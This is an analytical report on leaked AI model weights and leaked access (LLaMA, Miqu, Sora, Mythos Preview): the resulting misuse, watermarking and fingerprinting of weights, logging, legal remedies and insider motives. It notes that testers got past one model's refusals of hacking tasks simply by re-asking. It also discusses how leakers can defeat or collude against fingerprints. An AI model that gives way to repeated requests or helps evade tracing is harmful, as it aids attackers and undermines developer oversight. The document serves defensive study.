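Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan questioned how dangerous these models were. They noted that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They did not count students who cheated or websites that published careless AI articles, because those people wanted to save time or money, not to hurt anyone. They argued that the cost of writing had never been what held back spammers or propagandists. A spammer's main problem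 is finding the few people who will fall for a scam, and some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. Kapoor and Narayanan said that if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few more months, people should reconsider the danger.

Most of the known misuse was sexual. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* describes "Allie", a chatbot allegedly built on LLaMA that took part in text role-play involving rape and abuse. The Washington Post reported on it in June 2023. According to Futurism, the chatbot presented itself as an 18-year-old. Allie's creator probably used a leaked copy, because Llama 2 had not yet been released and Meta was unlikely to have approved an application to build a sex chatbot.

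Fortune found that the most popular scenarios on Chub, a role-play site, involved text-based child pornography. One person told the magazine that Llama's release had set off something like a gold rush for such services. But Fortune did not trace the site's models to the leaked files, and the site could have used Meta's later open releases instead.

No public evidence ties a wave of spam or phishing to LLaMA, so Ladish's prediction has little support and Kapoor and Narayanan's looks more accurate. But their test was weaker than they thought. They expected malicious use to be discovered because harmless misuse had been, but a bad AI-written article is easy to spot, while a phishing victim cannot tell which model wrote the email. A modest amount of LLaMA-written spam could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a very large increase would have been harder to miss.

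Shawn Presser, who had helped spread the weights, expected LLaMA to be "a huge milestone". He imagined people running models at home that had learned from their emails and could answer questions about their schedules. Within a week of his interview, people were running LLaMA on laptops and phones. He and the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante both thought open models would do more good than harm by preventing a few companies from controlling the technology. For LLaMA itself, the evidence supports their view, since the benefits are easy to document and the known harms are real but limited.

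Stella Biderman worried that the leak would discourage companies from sharing. Less evidence supports that worry, at least at Meta, which released its next model to the public.

### Free models and 36 minutes of video

Users began modifying Miqu soon after it appeared. Someone made a 103-billion-parameter version without training it from scratch, by repeating some of Miqu's layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. Others blended Miqu with public models. One blend, Midnight-Miqu, became popular for fiction and role-play. Its creator told people to use it only for personal purposes and warned that they were taking on any legal risk from using leaked weights.

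The size of that risk is unclear. Mistral never licensed the model to the public, but its contract did not bind strangers who downloaded the files, and the law on copyright in weights was unsettled. Meta's license for Llama 2 may also have applied. In practice, hobbyists faced little risk because Mistral left the files online, but a business that built a product on Miqu would have depended on Mistral's continued tolerance.

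That probably limited how much the leak hurt Mistral, because the businesses most likely to pay for its models had the most to lose by using a leaked one. The advantage to everyone else was temporary, because Meta released Llama 3, including a 70-billion-parameter version, in April 2024, less than three months after the leak. There appear to be no documented cases of serious harm involving Miqu.

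The Sora protest produced even less. Jake Elwes counted 217 videos, each no longer than ten seconds, so together they ran for 36 minutes at most.

The protest embarrassed OpenAI by publicizing the artists' complaints, but no good measure exists of how it affected the company's reputation. Many people who saw the clips praised them, and the press soon turned to the public launch. The later controversy over realistic fake videos made with OpenAI's own public app was a much larger problem for the company than the protest.

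### What did the Mythos group do?

The group that reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 said it had built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity requests. Nobody outside can confirm this. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, a member of the group provided the screenshots and live demonstration, so the group chose what reporters saw.

The requests themselves would be much better evidence. They passed through servers run by Anthropic or its vendor, so investigators could read them if either company kept records. Neither has published a review of the requests. Even with the records, investigators might struggle to separate the group's requests from legitimate work, because a contractor who evaluates models may have good reason to ask one to find security flaws.

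Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, but that does not rule out attacks on someone else. A lack of known attacks in April would not prove that the group had found nothing dangerous either, since a person who discovers an unknown flaw can keep it secret and use it later. None of this is evidence that the group lied, and it may have used its access only for the websites.

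Some people suspected that more dangerous groups had also got in. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had access, "it's already been breached by China." He was guessing from how easily the group had succeeded. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reported that in June a source told the news site Semafor that the White House had restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos 5, a later model. But according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government's concern related to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Both reasons could be true, but the suspicion about China remains unconfirmed, and nothing published connects it to the April group.

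### Why mild results in 2023 may not carry over

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for the lack of LLaMA spam also suggests why a model like Mythos could be more dangerous. LLaMA produced text, which spammers could already get cheaply. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Few people have those skills, so a model that supplies them removes an obstacle to attacks.

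Evidence that Mythos has this ability also comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks with flaws for an attacker to find. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

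Leaked access is more dangerous when the model finds flaws quickly. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, argued that Mythos had cut the time defenders have to fix a flaw from days to a few hours. This is an opinion writer's estimate, but the reasoning is sound, because someone still has to write, test and install a repair, and a model that finds flaws faster does not necessarily speed up every part of that work.

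### Would attackers have had these abilities soon anyway?

The main counterargument is that keeping Mythos private only delays the spread of its abilities. In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had improved enough to make the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks.

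Other closed models caught up even sooner. Ho (2026) reports in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

Some skeptics thought that small open models could already do much of what Mythos did. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested such models on the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos, and they recovered much of the same analysis. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described a second study with similar results. But Fort's team showed the models which code to examine and hinted at what to look for, so the test left out searching through a large program, a big part of what made Mythos useful. Fort's company, AISLE, also sells security tools, so it benefits if people believe that expert systems matter more than the model inside them.

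Direct comparisons give a better idea of the delay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar estimate. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges.

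| Open-weight model | What it roughly matched | Delay | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models on Epoch AI's combined cyber score | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 on three new ranges | About 5 months, counting to the release of its weights | AISI |

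The gap can be wider on the most dangerous tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, tested whether models could write exploits that let an attacker run any code on a target. The best models succeeded on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, succeeded on none.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in the fall that even a leak of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more attacks but no sudden collapse. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos, had been available for more than a month without obvious disaster. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, had held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

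A series of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

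GLM-5.3 may not test what Lambert thought it did. It launched in August, and if it was six or seven months behind the best closed models, as Barry estimates, it matched those of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. If so, its quiet first month is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had leaked. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better comparison, but its weights have been public only since November.

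Restricting Mythos could not keep its abilities from attackers for long, but Glasswing participants used the delay to find serious flaws, which software makers could begin to fix. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers could have searched the same programs at the same time, on their own machines, where nobody could watch or stop them. Safeguards built into the model would not have helped much. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

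The access leak that did happen in April was much less dangerous than this. It reached a small group, and Anthropic or its vendor could cut the group off. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that many attackers had avoided the best hosted models because the developers' records could expose them later. An attacker can run GLM-5.2 on eight H200 chips, out of the developer's sight. A contractor's account offers some of the same protection, because the records would point first to the contractor, but they could still reveal what the attacker was trying to do.

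## Can a developer find the leaker and act on the leak?

A developer can often trace a leak to a particular account or copy of a model, but it may not be able to tell who used the account or shared the copy. Researchers can now mark thousands of copies so that each can be traced to its recipient, and the best marks survive many of the changes people normally make to leaked files. Legal remedies are less certain. Meta got links to LLaMA removed by claiming copyright, but no developer appears to have sued anyone over the leaks described here.

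### Tracing a personal link

The LLaMA torrent contained an approved applicant's personal download link. Shawn Presser said in an interview, whose transcript he posted as shawwn, that he would be shocked if Meta didn't look for that link in its records.

A match would identify the applicant, but not necessarily the leaker. The applicant might have forwarded the link to a colleague or saved the files on a shared laboratory computer. Someone might also have stolen the link from the applicant's email.

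Download records could help narrow down who leaked the model. If Meta logged the time and network address of each download, it could check which addresses had used the link before the torrent appeared on 4chan. If the only download came from the applicant's university, that would point to the applicant or someone nearby. A second download from an unrelated home connection would suggest that the link had already spread. Downloads made after Presser publicized the link would not be useful evidence, because anyone could have made them. Meta has not said whether it checked its records or what it found.

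The weights probably contained nothing that identified the leaker, since the leaked files matched the official version, which suggests that every recipient got the same files. If so, the leaker could have removed the only known evidence by deleting one small script.

### Marking each copy

A developer can watermark a model's weights to help identify who leaked a copy. The developer gives each recipient a different code, usually a string of ones and zeros, and keeps a private list of who has which. Before handing over a copy, it encodes the recipient's code in small changes to the weights. If a suspect copy turns up, the developer reads the code from the weights and looks it up in the list. Researchers often call this kind of watermark a fingerprint.

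Some marks are patterns in a model's numbers, which a developer can read only if it has the model file. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, changed 50 rows of the table where a model stores a set of numbers for each word or word fragment. Each user's copy is marked in different rows, and the developer reads the marks with a secret key. To test a suspect model, the developer checks whether the rows fit the real key much better than they fit random keys. In an unmarked model, the rows should fit the real key no better than the random ones.

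A developer can also mark each copy by training it to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. The developer then asks a suspect model those questions. This works even if someone runs the leaked model behind a website and never shares the file.

The code should be longer than the minimum needed to give each recipient a different one. Nine bits allow only 512 codes, so a developer with 1,000 recipients needs at least 10, which allow 1,024. But with 10 bits, nearly every possible code belongs to a recipient, so if damage to the file changes one bit, the result will be another recipient's code about 98% of the time, and the developer will accuse an innocent person.

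Error correction requires extra bits. Suppose each recipient instead gets a random 30-bit code, and the developer accuses someone only if at least 27 bits match, so the mark can survive three errors. The chance that a particular innocent recipient's code matches that closely by coincidence is about 4 in a million. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one such match is about 0.4%, which is uncomfortably high for an accusation that could end a career. With 60 bits and the same allowance for three errors, that chance falls to about 1 in 32 billion.

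### How ordinary use damages a mark

A useful mark has to survive the changes that people usually make to a leaked model, even when they aren't trying to hide its source. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, can erase small changes that the developer made to them. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, can overwrite behaviors that the developer trained into it. Merging averages the weights with those of another model of the same design, which makes the mark fainter. Hobbyists quantized LLaMA within days of its leak and soon merged Miqu with other models.

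Some marks disappear when a model is trained further or merged with another. *DNF* (2026) compared several fingerprinting methods. After two more rounds of training, one earlier method's detection rate had dropped to 0%, while another's remained at 100%. The first method's marks also largely vanished when the marked model was merged with an unmarked one that made up about half of the result. The second method used rare strings of characters as its secret questions, which further training on normal text hardly affected.

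Merging a leaked model with another model can weaken even marks that withstand other changes. In *FPEdit* (2025), a fingerprint survived quantization almost perfectly but weakened as the unmarked model's share of the blend grew. This limits what a developer can detect, because a blend with very little of the leaked model will also contain very little of the mark.

A mark is less likely to survive a leaker who tries to remove it than a hobbyist who damages it by accident. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) showed that a determined opponent could defeat some published fingerprints with little or no loss in the model's quality. If a developer finds no mark in a copy, that is therefore weak evidence that the copy came from somewhere else.

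### Recipients who compare their copies

When marks differ between recipients, two recipients can also compare their copies, see where they differ and change the marks there to hide who they are. Boneh and Shaw described this weakness for software, documents, music and video in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*.

Colluding recipients could also incriminate someone else if the codes are short. Two recipients' 10-bit codes typically differ at about five positions, and the pair could produce any of 32 codes by choosing either bit at each of those positions. In the example of 1,000 recipients, about 29 of those codes would belong to other people.

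Conspirators who compare their copies can detect the code only where the copies differ, so it stays intact where they are identical. Boneh and Shaw designed collusion-resistant codes that use these hidden positions to identify a conspirator. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, made such codes much shorter by using more randomness.

In Tardos's scheme, the developer secretly chooses the probability of a 1 at each position in the code, then uses it to draw each recipient's bit at random. When the developer finds a leaked copy, it compares the code in that copy with each recipient's code. Matching bits add to a recipient's score and differing bits subtract from it, with rare bits counting for more. Innocent recipients should score close to zero, because their codes are unrelated to the leaked copy. The conspirators' total score grows with the length of the code, so with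 a long enough code at least one of them stands out.

*Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) gives the length of Tardos's code as:

ℓ = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(n/ε)⌉

Here n is the number of recipients, c is the largest number who might conspire, and ε is the chance of accusing an innocent recipient that the developer will accept. The brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 recipients, two conspirators and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false accusation, n/ε is a million and its natural logarithm is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The code needs 100 × 4 × 14 = 5,600 bits, whereas 10 bits would be enough to number the recipients.

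Guarding against more conspirators makes the code much longer, and guarding against 10 would take 140,000 bits. Adding recipients lengthens it far less. A program with a million recipients would need only 8,400 bits to guard against two conspirators.

Later researchers shortened the codes. According to *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), some versions for small groups replace the 100 with a number below 5, which would bring the example to under 280 bits. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, shortened the codes by setting separate limits on the chance of accusing an innocent person and the chance of missing a guilty one. This suits a developer that would rather let some leakers go than accuse the wrong tester.

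### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently begun to adapt these ideas to language models. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) used secret questions written in ordinary English, which are harder for a leaker to filter out than strings of random characters. For each question, they set aside the model's most likely next words, which together accounted for 80% of the probability, and chose the answer at random from the three next most likely. This made the answers uncommon but still sensible, so learning them did little damage to the model.

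The team put 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without a significant loss of quality. An earlier method that also used English questions, but with random answers, started to damage the model after 256 pairs. After further training on Stanford's Alpaca data, 77% of 1,024 pairs from the new method survived, compared with 9% from the earlier one.

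Nasery and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the false-positive rate:

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

Suppose a developer has 100 secret questions (M), chose each expected answer from three candidates (k), and requires 60 matching answers (m). An unrelated model should give the expected answer at most a third of the time, and its chance of reaching 60 matches is at most about 1 in 1.5 million. If the developer tests a suspect model against 1,000 recipients, each with their own 100 questions, the chance of a false match with any of them is at most about 1 in 1,500.

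To guard against conspirators, the team gave each secret question to a random selection of about 24% of the copies, so that any small group of copies would share some marks. They simulated 2,048 copies, with groups of three conspirators pooling their models to avoid detection. With more than 2,048 questions in all, or about 500 per copy, the developer almost always identified at least one of the three. Catching a larger group takes many more questions, but the group also has to run every member's model for each request, which soon becomes expensive.

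*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as motivation. A mixture-of-experts model has many subnetworks, called experts, but uses only a few for each word. In a marked copy, a secret phrase at the start of a request makes the model pick a particular expert. Each phrase reveals one symbol of the copy's code. The standard version has 16 symbols with four options each, enough for about 4.3 billion codes.

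The method takes little enough compute for a large program. The developer trains 64 small modifications to the model once and adds a different combination of 16 to each copy. For the smallest of the five models tested, the training took 1.3 hours on a single A100 chip, and making each new copy took 0.6 seconds.

Liu and colleagues identified the right recipient every time when they had the model's files, even among 10,000 recipients. They recovered 234 of 240 complete codes from the model's text alone. Further training left at least 98% of the symbols readable. They could still read the mark after quantizing the weights that held it, at any precision that left the model usable. Marked models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average, but one fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on a set of mathematics problems.

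The standard code also worked when conspirators averaged the weights of their copies. It identified at least one member of every group of up to 30 conspirators among 100 recipients, up to 8 among 1,000 and up to 5 among 10,000. A larger code raised the limit for 10,000 recipients to 20. These codes can be far shorter than Tardos's formula requires because averaging leaves a trace of every conspirator's code, but Tardos's guarantee also covers conspirators who alter the marks in other ways. The developer must also keep the original, unmarked model secret, so it cannot publish that model later.

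These are laboratory results, and no developer appears to have published a case in which such a method caught a leaker. Mistral comes closest. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, mentioned a watermark in the leaked copy, but the company has not described the mark. Mistral had only a few early customers, so a mark of three or four bits could have identified the customer whose copy leaked. If that customer's staff shared a single copy, finding the employee who leaked it would have required the customer's records or a confession.

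### Logs, alerts and revocation

For a hosted model, a log typically records which credential sent each request, when, and from what network address. Automated alerts flag activity that the developer doesn't expect from the account, such as a sudden rise in volume, connections from several countries on the same day, or requests for a model the person wasn't assigned. The developer can then revoke the credential, which disables every copy of it.

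Logs show which credential was used rather than who used it, a weakness they share with Meta's download link. If a reseller is using a stolen key, the log will point to the victim of the theft. In the Mythos case, it would probably have pointed to the contractor even if someone else was typing. But logging continues after the first leak, so the developer can watch how the account is used, question its owner and compare the owner's answers with the logged activity.

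The table shows how long outsiders kept each kind of access before the developer ended it or the story became public.

| Leak | How long the access lasted | How the developer probably learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA download link | Up to a few days in the torrent, then about two hours after Presser publicized it | Presser's posts |
| Sora app | About three hours | The protesters' own announcement |
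| Mythos Preview | At least two weeks, according to the group's source | Reporters |
| Oceanus, if the report is true | Hours | The reseller's public offer |

No published account shows that a developer's own alerts caught any of these leaks. The Sora protesters wanted attention and a reseller has to advertise, but the Mythos group tried to avoid detection and kept its access far longer. The table can't include leaks that stayed secret, so the typical leak may last longer than these cases suggest.

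A developer that can quickly tell which tester's credential leaked has less reason to cut off the other testers' access, as OpenAI did with the Sora artists and Anthropic reportedly did with its red-teamers.

### Contracts and trade secrets

A leaker who accepted a license or signed a confidentiality agreement has probably broken it, so breach of contract is the most direct claim. It works only against people who agreed to the terms. Meta could have sued an approved applicant for sharing LLaMA, but a stranger who downloaded the torrent had no agreement with Meta. Mistral's agreement was presumably with its customer, which might have been liable for its employee's leak. The developer would also have to show what the leak cost it, which is difficult if it was about to replace the model anyway.

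Lawyers disagree about how much protection contracts give. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* treats them as the last real defense, because other laws fit weights poorly. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers can rely even on contracts. Federal copyright law can override state contract claims that restrict the copying of material copyright doesn't protect, and they think it probably doesn't protect weights. However, they were writing mainly about terms for public models and services. A court would probably be more willing to enforce a tester's narrower, signed promise to keep an unreleased model secret.

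Such a promise also supports a claim under trade-secret law. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that a US trade secret must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't easily find it out. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The law firm thinks the weights of leading models comfortably qualify, and Mayer Brown (2025) lists weights among what trade-secret law can protect.

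A public leak destroys much of this protection. The developer can still sue the leaker, because the weights were secret until the leaker shared them. But once thousands of people have downloaded the file, the developer will find it hard to show, in a case against the next downloader, that the information is not generally known.

A leaker could also argue that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secret. Meta had relied on a license to keep LLaMA's files private, and a defendant in the Mistral case could have quoted Mensch's remark about distributing the model "quite openly". Personal links, watermarks and confidentiality agreements are therefore useful in court even if they never identify anyone, because they show that the developer tried to prevent leaks.

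In an access leak, the weights remain secret, so the developer keeps its protection for them. It might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized access to computers. Henderson and Lemley expect that law to be of limited use against people who merely break a model's terms. An outsider who used a contractor's account to reach a restricted model looks more like an ordinary intruder, so the law might fit the Mythos case better than most.

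### Copyright and Meta's takedown notices

Copyright would be more useful than a contract or a trade secret, because it applies to people who have no agreement with the developer and does not end when a file becomes public. But it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and Henderson and Lemley argue that in most cases it does not. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and an automated process sets the individual numbers, even though a developer chooses the data and the training method. Copyright also excludes purely functional material, and weights are essentially instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

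The best counterargument is that American courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They are also skeptical that a developer could claim weights as a compilation of its training data, since the developer usually collected that data from other people and the United States has no separate right in databases. European law has such a right, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* discusses whether weights qualify.

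Meta acted as if it had the legal right to have leaked copies of LLaMA taken down. Within four days of LLaMA appearing on 4chan, it sent a takedown notice to Hugging Face. On March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove *llama-dl*, the project in which Presser had shared a script for downloading the models. The company OpSec Online, which sent the GitHub notice on Meta's behalf, described Meta as the owner of the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA but did not explain why copyright would cover weights.

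GitHub took down Presser's page along with copies of the project that other users had made. Meta's representative said that all or most of the copies infringed the company's rights to the same extent. Because there were more than 100 copies, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. This made the weights harder to find, but they were stored elsewhere and remained available.

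The notice could get the material removed without anyone deciding whether Meta's copyright claim was valid. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website is not liable for what its users upload if it follows the law's procedure for removing material after a complaint. GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* calls this protection important to the company, so GitHub had good reason to comply.

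A user who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The website then normally restores the material unless the complainant goes to court. A counter-notice from Presser could have forced Meta to choose between letting *llama-dl* return and asking a judge to rule on copyright in weights. It is unclear whether he sent one, and no court appears to have ruled on Meta's claim.

Critics challenged the notice in public instead. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarized a Business Insider report under a headline saying that Meta used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against the law for everyone else. Meta could answer that training a model on a work is different from distributing an exact copy of the model. But the comparison was awkward for Meta because it needed courts to read copyright narrowly in other cases.

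### Has anyone gone to court?

There is no public sign that a developer sued a leaker in any of these cases, or that prosecutors charged one. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, after the LLaMA, Mistral and Sora leaks, that model developers had suspended some accounts but none had tried to enforce its terms by seeking money or a court order. No lawsuit or arrest appears in public accounts of the two Anthropic cases. A private settlement, or a customer firing an employee, might never have become public.

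Failure to identify the leaker cannot be the whole explanation. Mensch knew enough to blame a customer's employee, and several of the Sora protesters signed their names. AI companies do sue business rivals. Written Description (2025), a law blog, describes lawsuits by the AI company OpenEvidence against two companies it accused of attacking its system with manipulative prompts. A competitor can pay damages and may still be using what it took, whereas an artist or a graduate student probably cannot pay much. Suing a tester would also invite questions in open court about how the developer chose its testers and what it asked of them.

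## Why do trusted people leak, and how likely is a leak as a program grows?

People seem to have leaked these models for different reasons, including protest, curiosity and possibly money. In most cases, the public has only someone else's account of the motive. The chance of a leak grows as a developer admits more people to a program. With thousands of people, a leak can be likely even if each person is very unlikely to leak. Nobody knows how likely any one person is to leak, partly because some leaks never become public.

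### Who explained their own motives?

Protest is the best-documented motive for leaking, because the Sora protesters are the only program members known to have publicly explained a leak under their own names. They objected to working unpaid and to giving OpenAI good publicity.

The Mythos group's anonymous source said the group acted out of curiosity. The source had good reason to give a harmless explanation, but this one is more believable because the group had previously collected information about unreleased models as a hobby.

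Shawn Presser, who spread LLaMA because he believed in open access to AI tools, was not in Meta's program and did not post the first copy. The person who posted it is not known to have given a reason. Analytics India Magazine saw the torrent link on Meta's GitHub page as a joke, which might suggest contempt for the application process and would fit a belief in openness. But a single joke is weak evidence of such a belief, and whoever made it may not have been the leaker.

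Arthur Mensch described the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model as "over-enthusiastic," The Decoder reported. Mensch may have known what the employee said when caught, or he may have just chosen a mild word. The word suited Mistral because it avoided accusing a customer's employee of malice and implied that the model was worth getting excited about.

Money is the obvious motive for the reported sale of Oceanus, but the sale itself is only an allegation.

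| Leak | Likely motive | Evidence for the motive |
|---|---|---|
| First copy of LLaMA | Belief in openness, or mischief | Inferred from where and how the copy spread |
| Presser's copy of LLaMA | Belief in openness | Presser's own statements |
| Miqu | Enthusiasm | The developer's description |
| Sora | Protest | The protesters' signed letter |
| Mythos Preview | Curiosity | An anonymous source close to the group |
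| Oceanus, if the report is true | Money | Inferred from the reported price |

Leakers can also have motives they would rather not admit. Someone who posts a famous model on a message board gains attention there, even under a pseudonym. They may say they wanted people to have the model because that sounds better than wanting to impress them. The Sora protesters plainly wanted attention too, but for a cause.

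### Grievance, opportunity and warning signs

In security research, an insider threat is someone who misuses access that an organization gave them. CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected hundreds of such cases. In a study with the US Secret Service, Carnegie Mellon University (2006) defined insiders as current or former employees or contractors who intentionally exceeded or misused their authorized access. The center's most relevant work for AI testing is on outsiders with privileged access. In *Spotlight On*, Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) examined 45 cases involving contractors, temporary staff, consultants and employees of companies that provided outsourced services.

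In 34 of these cases, the person contracted with the victim individually, for example as a systems administrator. Revenge was the most common motive in this group, at 53% or 66% of cases (the study gives both figures). In the other 11 cases, the person's employer provided the victim with a service such as claims processing. None of those people sought revenge, and 73% wanted money. This may be because a contractor who hopes for a permanent job can feel betrayed by the client, while a clerk at a supplier may barely know anyone who works for the client.

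Weiland and colleagues illustrated the first group with a company that told a contract administrator it would eventually hire him. He began arriving late and threatened a manager who raised it. The company then decided to give the job to someone else and asked him to train that person. He still had privileged access, and he used it to create a fake account and plant code that would have damaged the network a week after he left. The new administrator found the account while checking records of remote logins. The company had seen the warning signs but had not connected them to what he could do.

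Their second example shows that opportunity can matter more than anger. A claims processor who was struggling to pay her bills noticed that expedited claims did not need a second person's approval, so she filed one false claim and waited a couple of weeks to see whether anyone noticed. Nobody did, so she went on to file more than 60, costing the company over $75,000 before a routine audit exposed her.

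All 11 people who worked for service providers used access they were authorized to have. Model testers who leak usually also use authorized access, so the standard advice to close old accounts promptly would prevent few of these leaks.

Weiland and colleagues advised companies not to raise false hopes of employment, and to remove a contractor's access by the time they deliver bad news about a job. The Software Engineering Institute (2018), the part of Carnegie Mellon that includes CERT, later advised organizations to watch for suspicious behavior from the hiring stage onward, deal with problems at work before they grow, and include business partners when assessing risk. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) called insiders' goodwill essential to minimizing intentional harm.

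### How far do these findings apply to testers?

The contractor in the Mythos case fits the research best, because evaluating models for another company is a contracted service. Weiland and colleagues excluded ordinary vendor-customer relationships, so the Mistral leak would not have qualified. The LLaMA leak would not have qualified either, if a researcher was responsible, because Meta had not hired its approved researchers to do anything. The Sora artists are harder to place because the protesters thought they were providing a service, while OpenAI described their participation as voluntary.

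The crimes in the study also differ from leaks. Of the 45 cases, 22 were sabotage, 13 were fraud and 10 were theft of intellectual property, which is the closest to leaking a model. Revenge was such a common motive because sabotage was such a common crime, and an angry administrator who wants to wreck a network has little in common with an artist who wants the public to try a video generator. The study's list of motives had no category for protest, curiosity or a belief that information should be free. The nearest category was prestige, which was the motive in about two cases.

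Unpaid testers may also have less to lose than employees, who risk losing a salary and a career if they leak. A tester with only a few weeks' access to a model may lose little besides that access, especially if the developer is unlikely to sue. But a short trial gives testers less time to build up a grievance, and they usually have access to much less than a systems administrator does. The research therefore does not show whether testers are more or less likely to leak than employees.

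Warning signs are harder to see from a distance. A manager may notice that a contractor is late or angry, but a developer may know a tester only through emails and a record of requests to the model. Complaints are probably the most useful warning sign the developer will get. If testers think they will lose their place for complaining, the developer may not hear about a problem until one of them leaks.

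The findings about grievance help explain the Sora protest. Like the disappointed administrator, the protesters felt let down while they still had working access, though he meant to cause damage.

Another case in the study looks much more like a model leak. A telecommunications company hired a law firm, which hired a document-imaging company, where a student was unofficially helping his uncle, an employee. The student took the telecommunications company's trade secrets and posted them online, and the FBI traced them back to him. The telecommunications company had probably never heard of him, and he would not have appeared on any list of people it had approved.

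### How the risk grows with the program

Suppose that each of n people in a program leaks with probability p, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. Each person has a 1 − p chance of not leaking, so the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for programs of three sizes. The values of p are invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

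| Chance that each person leaks | 50 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each member has a 0.1% chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not once the program has 693 members. Keeping the risk of a leak below 5% among 5,000 members would require each person's chance of leaking to be no more than about 1 in 97,000, and no application form can select people that precisely.

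The formula assumes that people act independently, which is wrong if they share a grievance. For example, 1,000 testers might leak only if the developer did something to anger them all. If there is a 1% chance of that happening, and each tester would then have a 10% chance of leaking, each person's overall chance is still 0.1%. But the chance of any leak is about 1%, compared with 63% in the table, and about 100 people take part when one happens. For the same average risk per person, a shared grievance makes leaks rarer but larger. The Sora protest fits this pattern because about 20 people acted together over the same complaints.

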